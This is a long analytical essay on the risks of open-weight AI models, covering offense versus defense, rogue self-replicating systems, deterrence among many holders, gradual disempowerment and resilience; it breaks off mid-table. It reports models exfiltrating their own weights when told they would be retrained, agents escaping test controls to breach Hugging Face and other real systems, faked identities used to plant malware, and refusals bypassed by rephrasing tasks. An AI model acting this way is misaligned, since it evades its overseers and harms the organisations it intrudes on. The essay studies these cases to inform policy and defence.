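According to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the companies that signed Nvidia's open letter in July 2026 claimed that broad access to AI capabilities helps defenders more than attackers. In a post a few days later, he agreed with the signatories on competition and customers' control, but on safety he thought it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more. He gave the example of biology, where he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available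 materials. He says defending against it would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US government's program to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines.

The difference in speed matters because diseases spread exponentially. If cases double every week, one case becomes about a thousand in ten weeks and a million in twenty. AI may help scientists design a vaccine sooner, but people still have to test, manufacture and administer it. Protective equipment also has to be made and delivered. Some viruses may have no vaccine, and Shevlane and Dafoe give HIV as an example.

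Defenders with a better model also may not have an advantage over attackers with a slightly worse one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that a defender with a very capable system for predicting how proteins behave may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker system. A defender with the better model can at least find software flaws before the attacker does, but in biology a lead of several months may not be enough.

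Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern could still hold in principle. The turning point would come when defenders had protected most people against most possible biological agents before anyone released one. Defenders can't know in advance which virus to vaccinate against, so they would need general measures such as early detection, clean indoor air and large stocks of masks. Publishing weights does little to fund any of these.

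Much of this is assumption. Hong and colleagues' trial tested beginners in the laboratory, not vaccine makers or public health agencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Amodei presents his scenario as a worry, and his company sells closed models.

Amodei's counterexample, if the scenario is possible, defeats the claim that access always helps defenders more, but not the weaker claim that it usually does, which could be true of software and false of disease. Amodei says he has never wanted a ban on open-weight models and regards those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He proposes compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, and wants the results to settle the question. Such tests could show whether a model helps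 someone make a virus, but they would reveal much less about whether hospitals and vaccine makers could use it to respond in time.

### Who is the defender in persuasion and surveillance?

Shevlane and Dafoe describe a case in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognize each other by voice, a weakness no company can patch. A firm can require its staff to call back before they pay, but every firm has to adopt the rule separately, and it takes extra time on honest calls too. Saxe predicts that criminals will fine-tune open models to run long confidence scams in convincing local language with little human supervision.

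Defenders might use published models to detect fakes. In 2019, researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, which could write fake news articles and help detect them. When they used the detector to filter Grover's articles before release, the articles that passed were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many of them. An attacker who can download a detector can therefore use it to choose which fakes to send. The experiment did not measure how many readers believed the articles, and Grover was far weaker than the models of 2026.

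How much defenders gain also depends on who they are. Shevlane and Dafoe note that the main defender against AI-written propaganda on a large social network is the company that runs the network. Facebook already employed many AI researchers and would probably have discovered the relevant methods itself. A regional newspaper or an election office that wants to check suspicious messages has no such staff, so it gains more from a free model.

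In surveillance, the attacker may be the government. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful AI and use it to gain military superiority and repress its own people. He points out that the state could train such a model in secret and give it only to its army and security service, so rules about publishing weights would not affect it. Those rules matter more for a poorer state that wants to search its citizens' messages and photographs but can't train its own model. It could use published weights instead, and no foreign company could see what it was doing with them.

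Those citizens can use open weights too. No company records what the dissident in Gladstein's essay asks the model on her laptop, or what a fraudster asks the same model. A court that sees the police as the defenders will count the lack of records as a loss, while someone who fears the police will count it as the main benefit.

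## Could open weights lead to AI systems that no one controls?

A dissident or a fraudster who runs an open-weight model decides what their copy does, but a copy could also end up running with nobody in charge of it. Someone might deliberately leave it to run on its own, a careless operator might lose track of it, or the model might act against the person running it.

### How could people lose control of a model?

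People might set a model loose for profit, as an experiment or as a weapon. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that earns money online, rents its own computers and passes some of the proceeds to its creator. A criminal group might prefer one that breaks into computers and keeps going after the police arrest the people who launched it. If the agent relies on a closed model, the developer can stop it by closing its account. The developer can't do this if the agent runs its own copy of an open-weight model. Training the model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection here, because people can remove the safeguards from published weights. The MIT researcher Casper reports in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that by late 2025 people had published about 7,000 models on Hugging Face with the safeguards deliberately removed.

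An operator can also lose control of a model through carelessness. Qu and colleagues note that an agent that pays its own bills can keep running after its operator loses interest or disappears. Publishing weights also creates many more operators. Suppose each one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing track of a model in a given year. Ten laboratories would then have about a 1% chance of at least one such loss that year, while 10,000 operators would average about ten losses. The laboratories run stronger models, so one of their mistakes could do more damage, but they also have security teams to notice it.

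Either an open or a closed model could act against its operator, but people can respond to a closed one in ways that are impossible once a model's weights are published. When Anthropic found that Claude had broken into an outside organization's systems during a test, it searched about 481 million transcripts for similar behavior. It found four incidents in total and no others as serious. Nobody could run that search for a published model, because the records, if users keep them, are on private computers all over the world. The developer of a closed model can also correct it for everyone or withdraw it. A closed model would also have to get its weights out of the developer's data center before it could run elsewhere, a step an open model doesn't need.

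### What would such a system need?

To keep running without an operator, an AI system needs computing power, money, access to accounts or machines, and a way to copy itself when someone shuts down its computer. Publishing the weights makes some of these easier to get.

| Need | With a closed model | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The developer supplies it and can cut it off | Any suitable chips that the system can rent or break into |
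| Money | The developer charges for each request | Rent for chips, or nothing on stolen ones |
| Access | An account with the developer, plus any others | No account with the developer, but cloud companies may still check identity |
| A way to copy itself | The system has to steal the weights | The system can download the weights again |

Qu and colleagues express the financial condition as an inequality in which expected revenue must cover the cost of running the model, renting computers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed attempts. They cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and the model MiniMax M2.5, which reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. Running it for a week would cost $168, so an agent with those earnings and costs would make about $32. One good week is weak evidence that agents can cover their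 costs, though. In a 2025 test built from real freelance projects, a leading agent completed only 2.5% of them.

Cloud companies' identity checks were still a barrier in early 2026, when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models couldn't reliably pass them. But someone who sets a model loose on purpose can open the accounts for it. Qu and colleagues add that some providers accept cryptocurrency, which a program can hold without an identity check.

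A rogue AI system that copies itself will spread only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone shuts it down. Suppose there are 100 copies and each makes an average of 0.8 new ones. After ten generations, about 11 are left. If each makes 1.2, there are about 619. Better security at cloud companies could therefore make a rogue system die out even if some copies escaped detection.

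### Can current models copy themselves?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the longest series of measurements of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power and passing a financial company's identity checks. On 11 of the institute's 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. Those two did best at simplified versions of the early steps (obtaining money and computing power) and struggled to install themselves on new computers and stay there.

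The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. A real system would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. With a 60% chance of success at each of four steps, for example, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. AISI also simulated outside services where it could. Its staff say that a model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but that passing all of them wouldn't prove that it can.

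In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research instructed language models to break into another computer, copy a working AI system onto it and start it running (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The open-weight models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT copied an open-weight Qwen model instead, because customers who rent a closed model don't have its weights.

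| Model | Weights | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 2 of 36 (6%) |

These counts leave out runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of 124 times, but the refusals were inconsistent, and the team could often avoid them by describing the task differently. In another experiment, the team started Qwen3.6-27B once on a computer in Canada. With no further human help, it spread to computers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The team then stopped it, while the last copy could still continue.

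The targets were much easier than real ones. The researchers gave each one a simple flaw, left login details within reach, ran no security software and told the model the target's address. Outside the laboratory, a model would have to find badly protected servers with suitable AI chips, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle to replication. Detection is harder to judge. Copying the larger Qwen model means moving about 119 gigabytes, which a network administrator could notice, but AI companies move files of that size every day. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while a 2024 industry report cited by the team gives a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

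Publication also helped in a way the team hadn't planned, because in some runs the agent worked out that the weights were public and downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own computer.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that on October 12 Anthropic published tests on smaller and cheaper hardware. The researchers targeted a network of eight simulated Android devices that they had deliberately left open. GLM-5.2 spread through all eight in four of five trials and reached seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test managed this without GLM-5.2's help. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device instead of copying itself.

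That leaves a gap between the models that can organize replication and those that fit on ordinary devices. The 27-billion-parameter model that succeeded in the Palisade tests ran on a single data center chip, but a cheap television box has far less memory. Anthropic connected 15 such boxes to run a 26-billion-parameter model, and together they produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, the model would need 71 to 150 hours to set up a new copy. Anthropic estimated that a network of two million infected devices would have about as much computing power for this purpose as 40 Nvidia H100 chips.

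Anthropic projected that models of around 30 billion parameters could reach the necessary ability by the end of 2026. It extrapolated from a general index of AI progress, which may not track this particular skill, and a more able model would still run slowly on such devices. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* nevertheless quotes Anthropic's researchers as expecting a future with agents on all types of hardware, "including some that aren't under human control." They advise making systems harder to infect and preparing for replicators that never go away.

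Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that defenders would easily detect the covert spread of a large current model because it needs so much storage and computing power, though better hardware may change this. Hintze also studied whether copies could evolve as living things do. A copied file of weights is an exact duplicate, so natural selection has no differences to act on. Models could introduce differences by training successors instead of copying themselves, but Hintze found this technically and economically infeasible for large models at present.

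All these tests measure whether a model can replicate when someone tells it to. As of late 2025, AISI had not seen a model try to do so spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite experiments that produced such behavior under special conditions. In one, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without those documents. Because a person who wants a model to spread can instruct it to, the evidence that someone could deliberately release a self-spreading model is stronger than the evidence that a model would start spreading on its own.

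### Why did the known escapes involve closed models?

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on closed models from OpenAI, which was testing the hacking skills of several models with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and took actions that didn't match the goals of their assigned tasks. The main model involved was an internal research model that only a few employees used and OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be "highly persistent and diligent," as CyberScoop quotes the company.

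The agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on July 11, and the company cut them off on July 13. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts about 17,600 recorded actions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

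Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had carried out the intrusion. On July 21, OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own and called the incident "unprecedented" (Cyber Daily, *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident*, 2026). OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident (OpenAI, 2026). Two independent firms published reports alongside OpenAI's on August 26 (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

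Other closed laboratories then found similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations, and the company later found a fourth case. These look more like carelessness by the operator. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company running the tests had left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Meta reported that its models had also hacked real systems. In early August, AISI and OpenAI disclosed more cases, including one agent that had faked identities to plant malware and another that had broken into a real website, according to Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026).

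A ban on open weights would not have prevented any of this. The breach also weakens the claim that central control guarantees supervision. OpenAI alone controlled the models and saw warning signs weeks beforehand, but the agents still got into Hugging Face.

But the count of known cases is probably biased in favor of open models. Closed laboratories had the strongest models, tested those models' hacking skills with fewer safeguards, and kept records they could search afterwards. Someone who runs an open-weight agent on a rented server may keep no records and has little reason to report an accident. So the lack of a known open-weight escape is only weak evidence that none has happened.

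The laboratories could also cut off their models once they knew what was happening. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into a system, breaking out of a test environment, and fully escaping. The first two had happened by October, but Sourbut still considered a full escape hypothetical. An agent that has broken out but still depends on its developer's servers stops when the developer turns them off. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can copy itself again before anyone finds the first copy.

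### Would stronger closed systems give enough warning?

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the danger of an open-weight model taking over is limited. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones and will probably stay there, so any dangerous ability should appear in closed models first. If the closed models are aligned, meaning they reliably do what people intend, they can spend those six months warning people and helping to plan a defense. They will still be stronger when open models gain the same ability, so he expects the defenders to have the advantage.

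Alexander says that nobody, including the companies that make closed models, currently knows how to align AI, so open-weight hobbyists aren't undermining control that the companies already have. On this view, either the closed models are aligned and provide a warning, or they aren't and the trouble starts with them.

The July breach suggests a case in between. OpenAI's models were not reliably doing what the company intended, but people could still cut them off. If closed models stay safe mainly because their developers watch them and can stop them, an open model with the same faults could be released six months later with nobody watching it. The closed model's failures would still be a useful warning, but they would not give anyone a way to control the open model.

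A lead also helps only if people use it. The selected defenders who used Claude Mythos Preview had about five months before GLM-5.3 caught up, but by November maintainers had fixed only a small share of the flaws on Anthropic's public list. Useful preparations for a rogue system would include securing servers with AI chips and checking who rents them, which also depend on many separate companies.

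*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, criticizes forecasters who leave out open models. It notes that Dario Amodei's nearly 20,000-word essay on AI risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, never mentions such models. Most of the defenses Amodei proposes assume that a company controls the weights. Even if Anthropic keeps control of Claude, people all over the world will run open models, many with few or no precautions.

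Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecast *AI 2027*, had answered an earlier version of this criticism. He guessed, though he wasn't confident, that in 2028 a small laboratory might publish a model equivalent to a closed model from February 2027. By then, he thought, governments would have an "army of superintelligences" that could probably find and stop a terrorist group using it. The essay replies that this would require surveillance and military intervention against open-model users around the world, which no country could impose alone. It also objects that models already give some early help with biological weapons, while the superintelligences meant to stop attackers don't exist yet. Its author still regards open models as an important public good and doesn't support regulating them today.

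Kokotajlo's answer works best if AI improves very quickly, because a lag of months then leaves open models far behind. If progress is slower, closed systems have a smaller advantage, but a rogue open model is also weaker, and ordinary security may be enough to contain it. The hardest case is an open model that can already spread by itself while the best closed models are only slightly better.

Alexander also points out that people who hold a model's weights can use it but can't improve it. An escaped system would have the same problem, so defenders would pull further ahead of it over time. The system might get around this by downloading and switching to a newer open-weight model, much as the agents in the Palisade tests downloaded weights from Hugging Face. Its abilities would then rise with each release.

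The warning argument therefore conflicts with the hope that open weights will prevent concentrated power. A short lag makes open models a better check on a would-be ruler, but it also leaves less time to prepare for a dangerous open model. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, people resisting a power grab would have had nearly the best tools available to the public, but anyone preparing for a rogue system with the same abilities would have had only about two months to do so.

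## Would many holders of powerful AI balance one another or lose control together?

If open models stay only a few months behind closed ones, many states, companies and individuals will have nearly equal AI. Supporters of the hedge expect them to keep one another in check, much as nuclear powers have. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. But Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that scholars still argue about how much of that was luck.

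### When do rivals hold each other back?

Rivals restrain each other if victims can tell who attacked them, retaliation would hurt the attacker, nobody can win by striking first, and nearly everyone who could attack wants to survive. States meet these conditions best and individuals worst.

| Condition | States | Firms | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims can identify the attacker | Usually, though more slowly for hacking than for missiles | Often, through records, staff and courts | Rarely, if they run a model privately |
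| Retaliation hurts | Yes, because they have cities, armies and trade to lose | Up to the value of the firm | Only if the police find them and they care |
| Nobody wins by striking first | Depends on the weapons | Usually, while courts work | An anonymous attacker may face no reply at all |
| Nearly all want to survive | Yes, with few exceptions | Yes | Yes, but a few exceptions may be enough |

Victims can usually trace a missile to the country that launched it, but a cyberattack or an epidemic is harder to trace. Five days after Hugging Face announced its breach, OpenAI acknowledged that its own agent was responsible. A private group running an open-weight model could have stayed silent. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect a "legibility arms race", in which governments use AI to see what people are doing and people use it to hide. AI could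 invent false identities and build financial structures too complicated to follow. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could also produce more activity than anyone can inspect.

Retaliation deters only those with something to lose. A company worth $10 million that causes $1 billion of damage can lose at most 1% of that amount. Bullock and colleagues add that nobody can punish an AI system as they would punish a person, so deterrence has little effect on a rogue deployment whose operator has disappeared.

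Among states, much depends on whether a first strike can disarm the other side. Bostrom describes how American war plans leaned toward striking first in a crisis until both superpowers had weapons that would survive an attack, notably missiles on submarines. Suppose a state would lose nothing in peace, 100 if its rival struck first, and only 10 if it struck first itself, because the rival would have little left to reply with. The state does better to attack once it thinks its rival is more than 10% likely to attack. If the rival's submarines would survive, so that the state would lose 90 even by striking first, that threshold rises to 90%.

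Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might make a first strike advantageous again. Open weights could make a first strike either more or less attractive. Copies of a model are hard to destroy, so a country that lost its main data centers could run them on whatever chips it had left. But an attacker who had practiced against the same model might shut down the power grid those chips need. More holders also mean more possible crises, since ten states form 45 possible pairs of rivals and thirty form 435.

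Powerful AI may be more worrying in some states' hands than in others. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites North Korea gaining the ability to kill billions as an example of a central risk. A government that wants to survive can still be deterred, so the danger is greatest when its leaders expect to fall anyway or think nobody will trace an attack to them.

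### Why would a million people be harder to deter than ten states?

Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could ban the materials and raid homes, but he expects that many cities would still be destroyed. Nuclear bombs happen to be hard to make. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

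Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He describes today's world as one where states can't reliably stop small groups in advance, no institution reliably solves global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody has good reason to be confident that it is false.

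The varied motives matter because a very small minority can't be deterred. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city even if they would suffer greatly for it, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

If each of N holders has the same chance p of attacking in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The values of p in this table are illustrative.

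| Holders | Chance that each attacks in a year | Chance of at least one attack in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 states | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 people | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 100,000 people | 1 in a million | 9.5% |
| 1 million people | 1 in a million | 63% |
| 5 million people | 1 in a million | 99.3% |

Each state in the table is a thousand times as likely to attack as each person, but the million people together are far more dangerous than the ten states. This could be true even if deterrence works very well on the people. If one person in 10,000 would otherwise attack in a given year, and fear of punishment stops 99 out of every 100, one in a million still attacks. Ten states with the same odds would produce an attack about once in 100,000 years.

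These are chances of an attempt, and most attempts may fail. If one in a hundred succeeds, a million holders produce about one success a century. The novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial mostly failed even with AI, so someone with a model is still far from having a weapon. The damage from each success also matters. Bostrom compares two technologies that each take five semi-skilled people a year to use. If the product is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a germ that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilization to be destroyed within a few years. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

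Reducing the number of people who want to attack helps less than one might expect, because nobody knows whether a future technology would need one attacker or a thousand to devastate the world. Halving the number of willing attackers would prevent devastation only if the original number was enough to cause it and half was not, so Bostrom guesses that halving it would cut the risk by 5% or 10%.

### What if every holder means well?

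A group can also do harm when all its members want to do good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a situation in which several people can each take an action that affects everybody, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. If it would do harm, the person who most underestimates the harm acts. The more people there are, the larger that underestimate is likely to be.

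Suppose several laboratories have each trained an equally dangerous model, and publishing the weights of any one of them would do harm. Each laboratory's estimate of the harm is off by a random amount, in either direction, that is typically as large as the harm itself. A single laboratory then wrongly concludes that publishing would be beneficial about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one laboratory publishes is about 50% with four laboratories, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty. These chances for several laboratories would be lower if they relied on the same evidence and so tended to make the same mistakes.

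The paper's historical cases include Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. They became a plague that ruined large areas of farmland. In another case, from the late 1970s, the staff of an American magazine pieced together how a hydrogen bomb worked and published it because they believed secrecy was fueling the Cold War. By the paper's estimate, only four governments knew the mechanism at the time.

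Bostrom and colleagues want people in this position to hold back, whether by sharing their evidence, deferring to the group, or demanding a higher estimate of the benefit before acting. In one version of the model, where good and bad actions are equally common, each of four laboratories should publish only if it estimates a benefit at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. The paper assumes that everyone cares about the common good, but real laboratories also want customers and prestige, which gives them further reasons to publish.

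*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support their rule. People who act alone sometimes break a bad consensus. The curse also works in reverse, because when any one member can block a good action, the most pessimistic member decides. If each of ten governments could veto any open release, they would block some that would leave the world better off. History is weaker evidence about irreversible actions that could kill very large numbers of people, since the world has survived everything that has happened so far.

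### Could people lose influence without any attack?

Bostrom includes a case in which no single act does much damage, but a great many people have ordinary reasons to do a little, as with carbon emissions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar for AI. Its argument does not depend on a coup, a terrorist or an AI system trying to gain power.

They start by observing that economies, cultures and governments mostly serve people reasonably well. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because none of these systems has ever been able to run without human work. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies make what people want because people have the money.

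AI that does most work better and more cheaply than people would weaken both kinds of influence. Strikes would lose their force, and income would go to whoever owns the AI. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60. AI then raises production to 1,000, while workers still receive 60. They may feel no poorer, but they now direct 6% of the economy instead of 60%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy until basic goods cost three times as much, the workers' 60 buys what 20 used to, and their loss becomes absolute.

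Wide ownership of AI doesn't stop people from handing decisions over to it, and may speed this up. A company with no rivals could keep people in charge of its decisions and accept a smaller profit, but if one of fifty companies with equally good models did the same, it would lose customers to others that let AI decide faster. Governments also tax and regulate human labor much more heavily than AI, which makes replacing people even cheaper. Young people have less reason to learn a skill that a machine may soon have.

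Deterrence does not help against gradual loss of control either, because there is nobody to deter. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this risk as unintentional, with many contributors and no single defining event. It concludes that much of the protection has to come afterwards, from how a society absorbs AI and whether it meets people's basic needs. Open weights could help a little by letting people own some of the tools, though this would give them little bargaining power.

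Voters might rebel long before they lost their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress while people lose power. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by bringing strikes or a change of government. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would make organized resistance harder. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss of influence. Their argument rests on incentives and has no data on how far the process has gone, so it shows that wide ownership does not guarantee human control, but not how likely people are to lose it.

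### How do free societies stay between despotism and disorder?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe liberty as a narrow corridor between a state strong enough to crush its citizens and one too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights. Bullock and colleagues apply this idea to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Future Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock compares the corridor to a highwire and each major technology to a gust of wind.

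A state could become despotic by using AI to watch everyone and enforce every rule. Police now leave many small offenses unpunished because they can't see them all. Bullock and colleagues give the example of a Tesla self-driving update that had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs. Regulators forced a recall in 2022, although people do the same every day at empty crossings. If cameras and AI made every driver's behavior equally visible, a government could punish every violation.

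The opposite failure occurs if individuals and private groups adopt AI faster than the government does. Tax offices, courts and police would face opponents they couldn't keep up with, and people would stop relying on them. Bullock and colleagues cite a test in which software identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the tax department was slow and inconsistent in acting on the results. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* predicts that slow governments will, by default, break up or shrink to a few core tasks.

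Open weights affect the balance by changing who adopts AI first. Dissidents and money launderers both gain a private assistant, which moves society away from despotism and toward disorder. But the government can download the same model and has far more computers to run it on. Whether a release moves a country toward the middle of the corridor depends on where it already is. A release that may help citizens of a police state gain freedom would help gangs take over a country whose police are already losing to them.

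Societies have recovered their balance before. Industrial workers became easier to organize and harder to suppress, and democratic governments responded in the early twentieth century with social insurance and formal bargaining with unions. The workers had power because factories needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need.

### Does resilience protect better than restriction?

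In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organizations are slow to adapt their work to a new tool. They think people would therefore have time to respond. They reject the choice between handing AI to a few and waiting for disaster, and argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

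Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies meant to keep powerful AI in few hands. Knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper, so such policies would need ever more intrusive enforcement. The policies would also concentrate power in the firms allowed to hold the models. If everyone depends on a few models, one flaw can hurt everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put defenses where attacks happen. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person, a closed model or an open one wrote it.

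Restriction and resilience can reduce risk by the same amount. The expected number of successful attacks a year is the number of holders times each holder's chance of attacking that year times the chance that an attack works. If a million holders each have a one-in-a-million chance of attacking and every attack works, there is one success a year on average. Cutting the holders to 10,000 reduces this to one a century, and so does blocking 99% of attacks while everyone keeps the model. But restriction fails if a single copy leaks, and resilience fails wherever a victim hasn't prepared. Restriction also gives the 10,000 holders an advantage over everyone else.

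Resilience looks more achievable for software than for disease, though software maintainers have been slow to fix known flaws. The claim that AI spreads slowly fits hospitals and ministries better than criminals, who don't need approval to try a new tool. The strongest argument against relying on resilience is the possibility of a weapon that has to work only once. Blocking 99% of attempts is excellent protection against fraud, but if each successful attack could kill a billion people, even one success every hundred years would be intolerable.

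### Could an attack bring the control that open weights should prevent?

Open weights could lead to concentrated control if a serious attack frightened the public into accepting it. In August 2026, Alexander predicted on Astral Codex Ten that criminals would use open models to cause billions of dollars in damage by hacking, and that everyone would then panic and ban such models. He thinks the public resists preparing for disasters and then overreacts when they happen, as with the September 11 attacks and Covid-19.

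He is neutral on open weights and doesn't campaign for a ban. He argues that they have many convinced supporters, so a fight now would use up the influence that safety advocates need for superintelligent AI, where the first warning may come too late. He also thinks open weights are one of the few ways people can own their AI instead of using it on a company's terms. He would be shocked if defenders managed to prevent the first disaster, but he wants to let them try.

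A ban on new releases would leave the copies already on private computers, so a frightened government would have to look for them. It might register AI chips, inspect the companies that rent them, and monitor what people run. Bostrom thinks that after several such disasters, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, and a system in which everybody wears cameras and microphones that AI checks continuously. If the price of this system fell to about $140 per person a year, he calculates, covering everyone would cost less than 1% of world output.

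States would also have to stop attackers who operate from other countries. Bostrom says one superpower strong enough to impose a plan on the others could in theory do this. He also lists the dangers, including despots who become immune to rebellion and a world government that nobody can replace once it adopts a bad ideology. He does not judge whether the protection would be worth these dangers.

Publishing weights to prevent concentrated control would then have helped to bring it about. An elected leader who wanted to remove the checks on their power would have a real emergency to cite, and dissidents who run models on their laptops would become suspects. Supporters of the hedge therefore have their own reason to prevent the first large attack, even if they think its direct damage would be bearable.

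Alexander's prediction depends on the first disaster being small enough to survive. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one and still bring a ban. On Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks by non-state groups, the median death toll is zero. But he concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that none may happen between the twofold and thousandfold levels.

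Suppose AI takes two years to get from one to the other. If serious attempts happen every five years on average, the chance of one in those two years is only about 33%. If AI also raises the rate to, say, one a year, the chance rises to 86%. Alexander expects attempts to become more frequent, and thinks hacking alone would alarm people enough. A published model can also improve suddenly for everyone, as GLM-5.3 did at building complete attacks, which makes small warnings less likely.

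Even a clear warning may not leave enough time. Bostrom points out that the superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament. He says a surveillance system would take years to build, while a newly published method of mass killing might leave only hours or days to respond. A government that waited for the first attack could then be too late to prevent the second and still end up with emergency powers.

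The US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the closest thing to a test. It came three days after their release and before any known disaster, which supports Alexander's view that governments can act fast. It also ended within weeks. But the models were closed, so the government could shut them down through one company and later let that company restore them. If the weights had been public, officials could not have known when they had found the last copy, so emergency powers to search for copies would have had no obvious end.

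## Who is delayed when weights are withheld?

Withholding a model's weights delays only the people who can't get a similar model some other way. A spy agency might steal the weights, train its own model on the hosted model's answers, buy access through a middleman, or use a foreign laboratory's release. A small hospital's security team can do little except wait. If the agency needs four months and the hospital needs a year, the agency has the capability eight months before the hospital does. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when withholding has this effect, and when it is still the better choice.

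### Four policies and three groups

Commey models a laboratory that has already trained a system useful for both attack and defense, and asks which of four release policies would be best for society.

| Policy | Who gets the system | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
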